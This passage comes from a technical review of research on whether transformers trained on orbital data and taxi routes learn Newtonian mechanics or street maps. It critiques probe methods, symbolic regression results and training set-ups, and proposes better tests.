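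| Method | 1 step ahead | 5 steps ahead | 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position over the orbit | 7.53 × 10⁻² | 5.53 × 10⁻² | 1.39 × 10⁻¹ |
| Repeat the last position | 1.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.37 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.04 × 10⁻² |
| Transformer | 1.90 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.56 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.74 × 10⁻⁵ |

When predicting one step ahead, the transformer's error is about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position. At a hundred steps ahead, it is about 1,000 times smaller, although the standard error of that figure is almost as large as the figure itself. The errors have no published units, but their size is consistent with coordinates scaled so that 50 AU equals 1. On that scale, a typical one-step error is about 0.007 AU, or half the width of a bin, so the network has little room to improve with these tokens.

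### The curve for orbits

The probe's curve for this network is far from the 45-degree line. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states. Replacing the linear oracle with a small neural network gave similar results. The published curves don't include an untrained network, so they don't show whether pretraining helped.

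The failure may be more basic than a lack of Newtonian mechanics. Vafa and colleagues do not describe rescaling the state's six components. If these are in AU, years and solar masses, then given the simulated ranges, position accounts for about 97% of the average squared distance between states. The synthetic labels are then close to linear functions of a planet's position at the labelled moment, and that position is already in the input. A network could do fairly well using those coordinates, without computing a velocity or a mass.

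The copies' failure at this is surprising and suggests a problem with how the network handles coordinates. Liu and colleagues point to one possible cause, which is that dividing space into tokens can leave neighbouring points far apart in the network's internal representation. A tester could find out more by drawing separate sets of labels that depend only on position, only on velocity and only on the star's mass. A poor curve for position would point to the coordinates, whereas a good curve for position and a poor one for velocity would be better evidence that the network lacks a Newtonian state.

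Vafa and colleagues also tried two changes that should have made the task easier, but the curve was still poor. They pretrained another transformer on 10 million systems of two bodies with comparable masses, each between 0.0001 and 0.01 times the sun's mass, and measured positions from the centre of mass. They also fine-tuned the network on two labelled points from each orbit and tested it on the rest of the same orbits, so that it could pick up quantities that stay constant.

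### Predicting the force of gravity

The probe tests many arbitrary functions of the state. Vafa and colleagues also tested one with a name, the gravitational force between a planet and its star:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ is the star's mass, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The force on the planet points towards the star.

#### Force vectors in our solar system

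In the first test, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer on the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system. They gave it the correct force vectors for a random 1% of the points and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were visibly wrong in length and direction. The oracle's predictions were accurate. For each point, it finds the two labelled points whose true states are most similar to that point's and averages their forces.

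The network needed very little physics for this task, because an arrow of length 1 that always pointed at the sun would be nearly right for most planets. The researchers divided the force vectors in each orbit by the longest one, which cancels both masses and leaves a length of (r_min/r)², where r is the planet's distance from the sun and r_min is the smallest value of r. The Earth's orbit is nearly circular, so this length stays between about 0.94 and 1. Even for Mercury, which has the least circular orbit of the eight planets, it never falls below about 0.43.

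This makes the network's failure more striking but weaker as evidence about gravity, because a network that cannot learn from about 80 examples to point the force at the sun has failed at something more basic than the inverse-square law.

#### Formulas for the force

The second test used only the magnitude of the force, in 10,000 simulated systems with one planet each. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 9,000 of these systems, plus two labelled points from each of the other 1,000. They then selected the 5,000 test points whose states most resembled those in the training data. They recorded the network's predictions for random samples of 1,000 points, calling each sample a galaxy.

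To find the law behind the predictions, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes the search in PySR, the program they used, as a loop that evolves, simplifies and optimises a population of candidate formulas. Each formula could combine m₁, m₂ and r with constants, addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and inverses. It could contain up to 20 symbols and operations, about twice as many as Newton's law needs.

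When the researchers gave PySR the oracle's predictions, it returned Newton's law for all five samples. For the transformer's predictions it returned five different formulas. The right-hand column describes how each behaves over the simulated range, if masses are in solar masses. (The symbol ∝ means that the formula leaves out a constant multiplier.)

| Sample | Formula | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
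| 1 | F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) | Tends to rise with distance and fall with the star's mass, the reverse of Newton's law |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) | Practically constant |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | Fluctuates wildly with the planet's mass |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | Fluctuates wildly and changes sign |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) | Rises and falls about 47 times as the star's mass goes from 0.5 to 5 |

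Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. They contrast this with earlier work in which a graph neural network yielded Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data, but that network's designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. The transformer didn't have those laws built in, and two features of the test also made its task harder than the oracle's.

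### A planet's orbit barely depends on its mass

The first is that the transformer could not have inferred the planets' masses from their orbits. A planet's acceleration is F/m₁ = Gm₂/r², which does not depend on its own mass, m₁. So a heavy planet and a light one that start from the same place with the same velocity follow the same path, as long as both are much lighter than the star.

The exact relation between the period T of an orbit, in years, and half its longest diameter a, in AU, is

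T² = a³/(m₁ + m₂)

The simulated planets range from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ solar masses. Around a star like the sun, replacing the lightest planet with the heaviest shortens the period by only 0.05%, as would making the star 0.1% heavier, but it increases the force by a factor of 10,000. Two nearly identical inputs can therefore have correct answers that differ by a factor of 10,000. The oracle doesn't have this problem because it receives the planet's mass as part of the state.

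How much this matters varies between the tests:

| Test | Effect of the planet's mass on the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Probe curve | Negligible in solar masses and AU |
| Force vectors | None, because dividing by the longest vector cancels it |
| Force magnitudes | Proportional, by a factor of up to 10,000 |
| Two bodies of comparable mass | Proportional, but the orbits contain information about both masses |

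The objection therefore does not explain the first two failures. Even with the six components rescaled to vary equally, the planet's mass would account for only a sixth of the average squared distance between states. But the objection could explain much of the failure to recover Newton's law from force magnitudes.

#### The added labels

The two labelled points from each test orbit reveal part of the answer. Both masses stay constant during an orbit, so F × r² does too, and one label is enough to calculate the force at any other distance in that orbit. If the force is 8 when the planet is 1 AU from the star, it is 2 at 2 AU.

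However, the transformer does not receive these labels as input when it makes a prediction, so it must store them in its weights during fine-tuning, then recognise the orbit and recall its value. This is possible, since fine-tuning went through each orbit about 64 times (10,000 steps of 64 sequences, spread over 10,000 orbits). But the task then tests memory for 1,000 separate facts as well as knowledge of how force depends on distance.

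The oracle's task is much easier because it keeps all the labels and looks up the nearest ones. The researchers also chose test points close to labelled states, so the nearest neighbours may often be points from the same orbit, which have the correct mass. In that case, the oracle can predict accurately with the right measure of similarity, without using the law of gravity. Its success confirms that PySR can find the law in accurate predictions, but it isn't a fair estimate of how well a network could do if it isn't given the planet's mass.

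#### Two bodies of comparable mass

The two-body variant is a better answer because both masses can be calculated from the orbits. If one body stays three times as far from the centre of mass as the other, it has a third of the other's mass. If the bodies are also 4 AU apart and take 80 years to complete a circular orbit, their total mass is 4³/80² = 0.01 solar masses, so the individual masses are 0.0075 and 0.0025 solar masses.

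In practice the masses may be hard to estimate, because such light bodies move slowly. At 21 AU apart, the same pair would take about 960 years to orbit once, but the recordings cover at most 500. The network would often have to infer the total mass from the slight curve of a short arc.

Symbolic regression on this network's predictions gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which Vafa and colleagues call nonsensical. This law is wrong, as it omits one mass and falls far too quickly at large distances, but it is closer to Newton's law than the earlier five. The force increases with one of the masses and decreases with distance. If r is in AU and 1/eʳ is scaled to match an inverse-square law at 1 AU, it stays within 50% of that law between 1 and 4 AU. PySR minimised the absolute error, to which close pairs with large forces contribute most.

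The variant therefore shows that unknown masses do not fully explain the failure. It also suggests that they explain part of it, although one formula from one network is weak evidence.

### Five formulas from one network

The second problem is that all five formulas describe the predictions of a single fine-tuned network. The samples differ only in which test points the researchers drew. If they drew all five samples from the selected 5,000 points, any two would share about 200 points. A network with fixed weights computes one function, so it cannot follow a different law in each sample.

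The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, a newsletter article, interpreted the formulas more literally, as different force laws that the model encodes for different galaxies. Vafa (2025) likewise wrote in a thread about the results that the model "recovered different laws for different galaxies". In the experiment, though, a galaxy is a random sample from one population of solar systems, and the input doesn't indicate which sample a planet belongs to.

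A network could use different rules in different regions, such as one for close planets and another for distant ones. Random samples would contain similar mixtures of these regions, so a stable search should find similar formulas from each sample. Testing for regional rules requires sampling the regions separately.

PySR was more likely fitting noise. For a planet of 10⁻⁵ solar masses, changing the mass by less than 0.01% moves the third and fourth formulas through their whole range of values. Such formulas assign almost arbitrary values to different planets, and a search that tries enough of them can match some errors by luck. The second formula is effectively a constant. The published table doesn't show how well any of the five formulas fits the predictions.

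The replication by Internò and colleagues is consistent with this. When they fine-tuned a transformer of the same size to predict force vectors, the correlation between its predictions and the true forces averaged 0.05 over 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, with a spread of 0.35. If the predictions in the original experiment were as poor, they contained almost no law for PySR to find. Internò and colleagues also print a formula for the fine-tuned network, but it matches the first one in the table with its constants rounded, so it seems to come from the original experiment rather than their own.

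They also applied symbolic regression to much more accurate predictions, which came from a linear probe on the network before fine-tuning. These predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces and an average error of about 25%. PySR's formula had a 1/r² term, but it added a separate term involving distance and the star's mass instead of multiplying by the masses. Errors of about 25% may therefore be enough to prevent symbolic regression from finding the exact law.

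#### A noise-matched oracle

A fairer comparison would give PySR predictions that follow Newton's law but contain errors as large as the network's. A tester could do this in four steps:

1. Divide each of the network's predictions by the true force.
2. Shuffle these ratios among points with forces of similar size.
3. Multiply the true forces by the shuffled ratios.
4. Run the same symbolic regression on the same five samples.

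For example, suppose the true forces are 4, 1 and 2 and the network predicts 5, 0.5 and 2. The ratios of predicted to true force are 1.25, 0.5 and 1. Shuffling them to 0.5, 1 and 1.25 gives noisy forces of 2, 1 and 2.5. The relative errors have the same sizes as before, but they no longer depend on the planet.

If PySR still finds Newton's law in all five samples, the network's errors have a structure that conflicts with the law, and Vafa and colleagues' conclusion becomes much stronger. If it returns five strange formulas again, the original five show only that the network's predictions were inaccurate.

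Two easier checks would also help. Running PySR several times on one sample would show how much the search itself makes the formulas vary. Applying each formula to the other four samples would show whether the five are interchangeable. If the second formula fits the first sample as well as the first formula does, there is no evidence of two laws.

#### Fitting exponents instead

Symbolic regression may be the wrong tool here, since the tester already knows which law to test for. Taking logarithms turns Newton's law into a sum:

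log F = log G + log m₁ + log m₂ − 2 log r

A linear regression of the logarithm of the predicted force on the other three logarithms should therefore give coefficients of 1, 1 and −2, each with a confidence interval. For a network that has learned the inverse-square law but not the planet's mass, the regression would give a coefficient near −2 for distance and a poor one for m₁, so this method also separates the mass problem from the others. The predicted forces must be positive for their logarithms to be defined.

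Fine-tuning on the logarithm of the force would also help. The force on the heaviest planet at 0.3 AU from the heaviest star is about two billion times the force on the lightest planet at 42 AU from the lightest star. The experiment's fine-tuning minimised squared error on the unscaled forces, so a few heavy planets close to their stars could dominate the error, and mistakes on the other planets would then have little effect on training.

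### Language models and physical laws

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small trial with three large language models that were current in mid-2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not fine-tune these models, and the full probe would have been expensive, so they put the data in the prompt. Each model was given 450 positions of a planet around its sun, with the force magnitudes for ten of them, and was asked to predict the remaining magnitudes. The researchers labeled the magnitudes "outcomes" in the prompt and didn't mention force. They repeated this for five solar systems.

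The published example prompt shows how to solve the task. The planet starts about 27 AU from the sun, and two of the early outcomes are 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.909 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying either outcome by the squared distance at that moment gives about 0.0212. The squared distance at the last position is 656.5, so the missing outcome is 0.0212/656.5, or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

Most of the models' answers were poor. Symbolic regression gave F ∝ m₁ for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and F ∝ 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude Sonnet 4. None of these formulas includes distance, but the experiment's design may be partly responsible. In the example, the force changes by only about 11% from the first position to the last, while planets' masses can vary by a factor of thousands between systems. A model that gave the same typical force at every position in a system would be roughly right, and its answers would seem to depend only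 on mass. The five systems also provide only five values of each mass, and many formulas can fit so few values.

In the trial, these models often failed to recognise a familiar law in unlabelled numbers, but this doesn't measure their inductive bias. A version of the probe for language models would put many synthetic functions of the same orbits into separate prompts and compute the curve from the answers.

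*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and Melchior, 2026) has since tested newer language models on the harder problem of finding laws of motion that differ from those in our universe. A model proposes several rounds of experiments in a simulated world, receives the raw trajectories, and then submits an explanation and a Python program that implements the law. The best of eleven leading models passed only half of the worlds, and the models consistently failed where they had to uncover hidden structure. Openly available models did much worse than commercial ones, both at designing informative experiments and at drawing conclusions from the data.

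A stricter benchmark, in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (October 2026), produced lower scores. A model counts as having discovered the altered laws only if its report describes them correctly and the record of its exploration supports the report. The description must identify each altered law, the objects it affects, the conditions under which it applies and any constants that the model could have measured. Another language model judges the reports.

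OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra met both requirements 16.7% of the time, and the other eleven models never did. Claude Opus 5 described the laws correctly in 16.7% of cases, close to GPT-6-Astra's 19.0%, but none of its reports met the standard of evidence. GPT-6-Astra met that standard 97.6% of the time, often without stating the full law, because well-supported ordinary observations also count.

Both benchmarks test whether a model can work out a law when asked, and they let it plan experiments, reason at length and revise its hypotheses. The probe required the orbit network to generalise from a few labels without such reasoning. A language model that does well on the benchmarks could still generalise poorly when fine-tuned on a hundred examples.

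## Finding out whether the training set-up caused the failure

The orbit network may have failed the probe because of a limit of transformers or because of how Vafa and colleagues trained it. Liu and colleagues examined three training choices: how the network receives positions, whether its training inputs contain errors, and how much of the past it can see. They concluded that an ordinary transformer can compute gravitational forces if all three are right. Their experiments support part of this conclusion, but Liu and colleagues did not rerun the inductive bias probe on the retrained networks, so the cause of the original failure is still uncertain.

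### Positions as separate tokens

Vafa and colleagues divided each axis into 7,000 bins, so the original network received each coordinate as a bin rather than a number. It represented each bin by an embedding, a list of 768 adjustable numbers that starts out random. At first, therefore, the embeddings of neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The training loss does little to correct this directly, because it depends only on the probability of the correct bin, so a miss by one bin can increase the loss as much as a miss by a thousand.

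Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the released network's embeddings to see whether the embeddings formed a map. The probe recovered each coordinate with an R² of about 0.86, where R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for and 1 is perfect. This still leaves a large error. The 7,000 bins are spread evenly over 100 AU, which gives them a standard deviation of 28.9 AU, so the typical error is √0.14 × 28.9, or about 10.8 AU. That is more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. When they plotted a circular orbit as the embeddings represent it, the circle broke up into four fuzzy clouds, one for each quadrant.

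Errors in position produce larger relative errors in force, because force is proportional to 1/r², where r = √(x² + y²) is the distance. A 10% error in distance becomes an error of about 20% in force. For the inner planets, an error of 10.8 AU makes the distance unusable.

Bins could also interfere with the probe's fine-tuning. A hundred labelled points fall in at most 100 of the 7,000 bins on each axis. What the network learns at one position carries over to nearby positions if neighbouring bins have similar embeddings. Otherwise, the labels give it little help with the other 98% of bins, which would explain why the fine-tuned copies did badly even though the synthetic labels probably depended mostly on position.

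#### When a map forms

To find out when embeddings do form a map, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on sine waves. With V bins and D training tokens, the unexplained variation closely followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

With 256 bins and 25,600 tokens, this gives an unexplained variation of 0.007, or an R² of 0.993. Doubling the number of bins multiplies the unexplained variation by 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by 2.2. The data must therefore grow slightly faster than the number of bins to keep the map equally good. Making the embeddings longer than about eight numbers hardly helped.

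The formula can't be extended to the original network. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens it gives about 10⁻⁷, but the actual figure is 0.14. Liu and colleagues fitted it to at most 1,024 bins and about 100,000 tokens. When they trained with 7,000 bins on up to 100 million tokens, the gains from more data slowed markedly. Cutting the number of bins to 128 helped much more, but on the original axes each bin would then be 0.78 AU wide, about the width of Mercury's orbit.

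*The Geometric Alignment Tax* (Raju, 2026) found a similar problem in other simulated systems. Raju trained small networks on values divided into 256 bins, then replaced the output layer, which gave a probability for each bin, with one that gave a number. He measured how much altering 1% of the values in a sequence distorted a network's representation. The new output layer reduced the distortion by a factor of 2.8 for a transformer and 8.5 for a hybrid network. The inputs were still in bins, so at least part of the problem came from predicting bins rather than reading them.

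None of this proves that the bins caused the failure. The original network's one-step predictions were accurate to about half a bin, so its later layers must recover the order of the bins in some form that a linear probe of the embeddings misses. In Internò and colleagues' replication, a linear probe of the network before fine-tuning also predicted forces fairly well. Embeddings that represent the order of the bins poorly make it harder to learn from a hundred labels, but the network may still have usable information about distance.

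### Continuous coordinates and noise

The alternative to bins is to give the network x and y as numbers and train it to output the next x and y. Vafa and colleagues tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the network always continues from true positions in training, but has to continue from its own slightly wrong outputs when it generates an orbit. The errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Bins limit the errors because every output has to be one of a fixed set of positions.

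To fix this, they added random noise to the past positions during training but kept the true next position as the target, so the network learned to continue from imperfect inputs. They tested this on simulated elliptical orbits around a fixed sun, with semi-major axes (half the longest diameter) between 0.5 and 2 units. Each network received 50 positions and generated the next 50.

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 units worked best. With the best noise level and the best number of bins, continuous coordinates gave lower errors than bins for every size of training set. Without noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than bins on large training sets, and Vafa and colleagues probably made that comparison. Their choice of bins was therefore reasonable on the evidence they had, but continuous coordinates with noise were a better option.

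### Two past positions or a hundred

Even with continuous coordinates and noise, the force could not be read precisely from inside the network. Liu and colleagues then varied how many past positions the network could use, and used linear probes at every layer to look for the force and the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse.

| Positions visible | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
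| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Probes of the network given two positions leave 0.1% of the variation in force unexplained, compared with 10% for the network given a hundred. The caption of an appendix plot states the reverse, but the main text and its plots agree with these figures. Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian.

The Keplerian networks predicted orbits more accurately, probably because the observations are noisy. In these data, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves about 0.2 units between observations. If each position is off by about 0.1 units in each direction, two positions give a very poor estimate of the planet's velocity, but the errors largely average out over a hundred positions. A developer who chose the more accurate network would therefore get the one in which force is harder to read.

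A two-position limit would probably not have prevented the original failure, because the network's data were different. Liu and colleagues fixed the central mass, so two positions and the time between them are generally enough to predict the third. In the original data the star's mass varies, so a network needs at least a third position to infer that mass from how sharply the path bends. The original sequences also interleave the planets, so a planet's last two positions can be ten or more observations apart. With six-month steps, a planet like Mercury would orbit about twice between those positions.

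A model with a long context could still use a force-based method. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes one way this could work, in which attention builds up a state from past observations and later layers advance it by one step. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark found evidence of a similar method in transformers that predict oscillators, such as a weight on a spring. The friction and frequency varied between examples, so the networks had to infer them from earlier observations. Their internal activity encoded the matrix that carries position and velocity forward by one step, and editing that encoding changed the predictions as the mathematics implies. These networks received velocities as well as positions, which made the state easier to find.

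Liu and colleagues report no such edit for orbits, and a probe can recover a quantity that doesn't affect a network's output. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict the next state of an orbiting body. A linear probe recovered the orbit's energy with an R² of 0.80. When the researchers replaced the energy signal with one from a different orbit, the change in the prediction was almost uncorrelated (−0.02) with the difference in energy. Around a fixed mass, the energy per unit of the planet's mass depends only on the semi-major axis, so the ellipse parameters in Liu and colleagues' networks might also have little effect on the output.

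### The same states in different coordinates

"Newtonian" and "Keplerian" sound like rival accounts of the world, but around a fixed central mass they can describe exactly the same states. Let **r** be the planet's position relative to the star and **v** its velocity, with lengths r and v. The ellipse follows from

1/a = 2/r − v²/GM

**e** = [(v² − GM/r)**r** − (**r**·**v**)**v**]/GM

Here a is the semi-major axis and M is the star's mass. The vector **e** points towards the planet's closest approach to the star, and its length is the eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 for a long, thin ellipse. The position **r** also shows where on the ellipse the planet is.

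The conversion also works in reverse. The ellipse and the planet's place on it give **r**, and the first formula then gives the speed. The velocity is tangent to the ellipse, so the only other fact needed is which way round the planet travels. If the star's mass varies, adding the orbital period is enough, because Kepler's third law gives the mass from the period and a.

The original simulator used the Keplerian description itself. Vafa and colleagues drew a semi-major axis and an eccentricity at random for each orbit, then solved Kepler's equation to find the planet's position at each moment.

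#### Why only the continuous score changes

A one-to-one change of coordinates, such as switching to "mine" and "yours" labels in Othello, leaves R-IB and D-IB unchanged. This is because it never merges or splits states, and any function of the old coordinates is also a function of the new ones.

The continuous score also depends on how far apart states are and on which functions are linear, and both can change. Consider three planets, with GM = 1:

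| Planet | Position | Velocity | Semi-major axis | Eccentricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| B | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| C | (1, 0) | (0, 1.3) | 3.2 | 0.69 |

A and B are on opposite sides of the same circular orbit, and C is at the same point as A but moving faster. In position and velocity, A is 0.3 from C and 2.8 from B. The Keplerian coordinates here are a, the two components of **e**, and a point on a circle of radius 1 that represents the place on the orbit. In these coordinates, A is 2.3 from C and 2 from B, so its nearest neighbour changes from C to B.

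A learner that generalises smoothly in Keplerian coordinates would tend to make similar predictions for A and B, but the oracle, which uses linear functions of position and velocity, separates them widely. The learner's curve could then fall well away from the 45-degree line even if the learner had lost no information about the state. So Vafa and colleagues' statement that their probes "only depend on state equality" is true of their scores for finite state spaces but not of the score they used for orbits.

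Changing the coordinates of a model's input can affect how well it learns. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a model called LeWM the complete state of a cart with a pole attached. The model's task was to swing the pole upright. They passed the state through up to three layers that scrambled the coordinates without losing information. The model solved the task with zero or one layer but failed with two or three.

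Even so, Keplerian coordinates are probably not the main reason for the original failure. A network that continues an ellipse also needs the planet's current position, and the original labels seem to have depended mostly on that. The poor map of bins better explains errors on those labels.

A tester can check this by running the continuous probe twice, once with labels linear in position and velocity and once with labels linear in Keplerian coordinates (the ellipse parameters and the place on the ellipse). If only the second curve is good, the network holds the state but generalises in Keplerian coordinates. The tester can also use pairs of inputs for which the choice of coordinates doesn't matter. A planet returns to the same state after each full orbit, so if the period is a whole number of time steps, inputs that end one orbit apart should get the same prediction. Two different orbits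 that cross at a point give pairs with the same position but different states.

Neither check shows how the network computes the next position. To find out, a tester could give the planet a sudden push partway through a sequence. A network that fits one ellipse to all the earlier points should predict badly for some time after the push, while one that steps forward from the latest state should recover after a few observations.

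### Retraining before blaming the architecture

A failed probe is a result about one trained network. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) makes a broader claim when it cites the orbit experiment as showing that models "consistently fail to internalise Newtonian mechanics". Liu and colleagues' results are good evidence that the failure is not a general limit of transformers, because the same kind of network encoded force almost perfectly after they changed the inputs and context.

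They overstate their case, however, when they write that without their three inductive biases "it is impossible to learn" the underlying law. Their experiments compare a limited number of set-ups, and a later study improved force learning without two of the three biases.

*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) kept the 7,000 bins and a context of 999 observations but made two other changes. One network predicted each planet's movement relative to its star instead of its absolute position, and it also learned to predict how its internal representation of a planet would change as the planet moved. The researchers then fine-tuned it with 25 force labels per orbit and tested it on 424 other points on each orbit. They measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles.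 Over 16 cases based on the eight planets of our solar system, the average cosine was 0.544, compared with 0.337 for the plain network.

This is the closest anyone has come to repeating the original force test after changing the pretraining, and the improvement is only partial. Always pointing at the star would score 1, and the average of 0.544 is what a network would get if its predicted direction were always off by about 57 degrees. The comparison also used only one pretraining run per network.

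Other results from the same study show why one run is not enough. Christou and colleagues trained the plain network five times, changing only the random seed, and its average squared error in forecasting orbits ranged from 0.08 to 2.97 AU². Training it to report angular momentum as well reduced the error for all five seeds and lowered the mean from 0.86 to 0.14 AU². But a change that improves forecasts may not help the network learn force, since the average cosine for force was 0.29 with or without this extra training.

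Transformers in other settings have learned relationships that hold beyond their training data. *LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) studied one that predicts radar signals from the recorded movements of a person walking. By the Doppler law, the frequency shift is proportional to the walker's speed towards or away from the radar, but the training data contained neither quantity. The researchers scaled that part of the walker's motion up and down and measured how closely the predicted frequency followed. Half of the network's components were enough to recover 91% of its agreement with the law. The network's inputs are continuous positions from a limited window of time, so its success fits Liu and colleagues' account, though the Doppler law is much simpler than gravity.

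A network may also learn something more general than the law under test. In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026), small transformers trained on one system were given only the recent history of an unseen system, and they forecast it better than simple baselines did. The researchers repeated this with 100 pairs of systems. A probe for one set of equations could easily miss such an ability.

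A tester who gets a poor result and is able to retrain should start with small networks, as Liu and colleagues did. The most useful comparison would train networks on each combination of coordinate type (binned or continuous) and context length (short or long), using several random seeds per combination, and include an untrained network for reference. The short context must be long enough to reveal any masses that vary. The tester should then run the inductive bias probe on every network, using the separate position and velocity labels suggested earlier.

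If binning the coordinates is the main problem, continuous coordinates should improve the curve for position at either context length. If the long context is the problem, shortening it should help mostly with velocity. If a network fails the probe even though linear probes can recover force and velocity from it almost perfectly, the problem is probably how fine-tuning uses that information, not what the network learned during pretraining.

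## Telling missing structure from structure the model does not use

Even with a sound training set-up, a low probe score has at least three possible explanations. The network may never have learned the postulated states. It may represent them, while fine-tuning on 100 examples fails to connect them to the new output. Or fine-tuning may damage a representation that the network had before. In all three cases the fine-tuned copies make predictions that don't follow the states, so R-IB and D-IB cannot tell the cases apart. A tester who looks inside the network would expect to find different things:

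| Explanation | State readable before fine-tuning | State readable after fine-tuning | Editing the internal state changes the new output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure absent | No | No | No |
| Structure present but unused | Yes | Yes | No |
| Structure disturbed by fine-tuning | Yes | Less well | Weakly or not at all |

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the structure is absent, the developer has to change the pretraining, as Liu and colleagues did for orbits. In the other two cases, fine-tuning the model differently might be enough.

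### A faithful map behind illegal turns

The clearest example of hidden structure comes from the taxi network trained on random walks through Manhattan, whose behaviour had suggested an incoherent street map. Beckmann and colleagues looked for a map inside the network by averaging its activity over many visits to each intersection and subtracting the overall average. This gave each intersection its own direction in the activity, called its feature. To read the taxi's position during a new ride, they found the intersection whose average activity was closest to the current activity. This method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

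They then tested whether the network uses these features. Suppose the taxi is one block south of its destination, so the right move is north. The researchers subtracted the feature of that intersection and added the feature of the intersection one block west of the destination. If the network relies on the features, its next move should be east. In a sample of 200 such cases, the network made the move that suited the new position 93% of the time. It made that move 8% of the time when they used the features of random intersections, and never without an edit. In a larger set of cases, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the intersections they could test.

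A map must also represent how streets connect intersections. For each of the eight possible moves, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict the feature of the intersection that the move leads to. The probes identified the correct next intersection for 89.2% of legal moves from intersections held out of training, compared with 0.03% for probes trained on shuffled targets. In a second test, the researchers inserted an intersection's feature and gave the network a move. The correct feature grew most for 76.6% of streets.

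Together with the position edit, this is strong evidence that the network has a map and uses it to choose moves.

### How overlapping features cause errors

The network has to fit features for 4,516 intersections into 1,600 dimensions, and most of their variation lies in only 244. The features therefore overlap, which researchers call superposition. The angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour averages 48° (a cosine of about 0.67).

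Suppose the feature for the true position has a strength of 100. Because the two features overlap, the neighbour's feature registers about 67, so random activity must favour the neighbour by more than 33 to make it look like the current position. If the true signal weakens to 40, the neighbour's feature registers about 27, and random activity only has to favour it by about 13.

In the taxi network, the signal weakens most when the taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its destination, which almost never happens in the training rides. Training rides typically start nine moves from the destination, whereas the rides Vafa and colleagues used in 2024 to draw the network's implied map typically start 32 moves away. In those test rides, positions at least 60 moves into the ride and at least 20 from the destination make up 5.4% of all positions but account for 57% of the rides that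 leave the map.

Two kinds of edit support this explanation. Just before an illegal move, removing the stray activity from the position features eliminated between 63% and 90% of the probability of illegal moves, depending on the type of failure. The researchers also reinforced the correct position by adding its feature after every move:

| Test | Without reinforcement | With reinforcement | Share of failures removed |
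|---|---|---|---|
| Rides that stay on the map | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Rides that reach the destination despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Pairs of routes that pass the compression test | 52.4% | 69.1% | 35% |

Reinforcement supplies the true position from outside, so it can't repair the network in normal use. It shows that the rest of the network can make good use of a clear position signal. But most failures on the last two tests remained, so a weak signal at the layer the researchers edited only partly explains the failures on those tests.

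Another experiment shows how much a behavioural score can depend on something other than the map. The researchers took 60 pairs of routes to the same intersection and changed only the destination. As the destination moved from a few blocks away to more than 60 blocks away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The network's activity at the end of the routes still identified the correct intersection in 419 of 420 cases. The score fell because longer continuations gave the network more chances to make a mistake in tracking its position.

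### Grouping by legal moves can coexist with a map

Intersections that allow the same moves tend to have similar features. Beckmann and colleagues call this *affordance packing*, where an affordance is a move that an intersection allows. Confusing two such intersections usually does no harm, and the network can use its record of recent positions to recover the correct location. When the network recovered from an error, the wrong intersection typically allowed all the same moves as the right one. In one common type of error that ended in an illegal move, the typical overlap in allowed moves was a third.

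The researchers also followed a smaller network through training. After 3,000 steps, its features gave exactly the right set of legal moves for 98% of intersections, but only 22% of intersections could be reliably identified from the features. By the end of training, both figures were about 99%. The features still clustered by legal moves, though slightly less than before. In this one run, the network learned to distinguish kinds of intersection before it learned to distinguish individual intersections.

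Beckmann and colleagues conclude that a bias towards legal moves can coexist with a faithful map and even make the network more reliable. Their evidence is good, and it weakens any argument that a network lacks the full state because it tends to merge states with the same legal moves.

But it does not contradict a low D-IB, and may help to explain one. Suppose fine-tuning adjusts only a linear output layer. A training step on one intersection then changes the prediction at another in proportion to how much their activity overlaps. Counting only the position features, the prediction would move about 67% as far at the nearest neighbour, about 23% as far at an average intersection with the same legal moves, and about 7% as far, in either direction, at an arbitrary intersection. With few labels, predictions would therefore spread among intersections with the same legal moves, even though the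 network distinguishes them all.

### What the taxi results leave open

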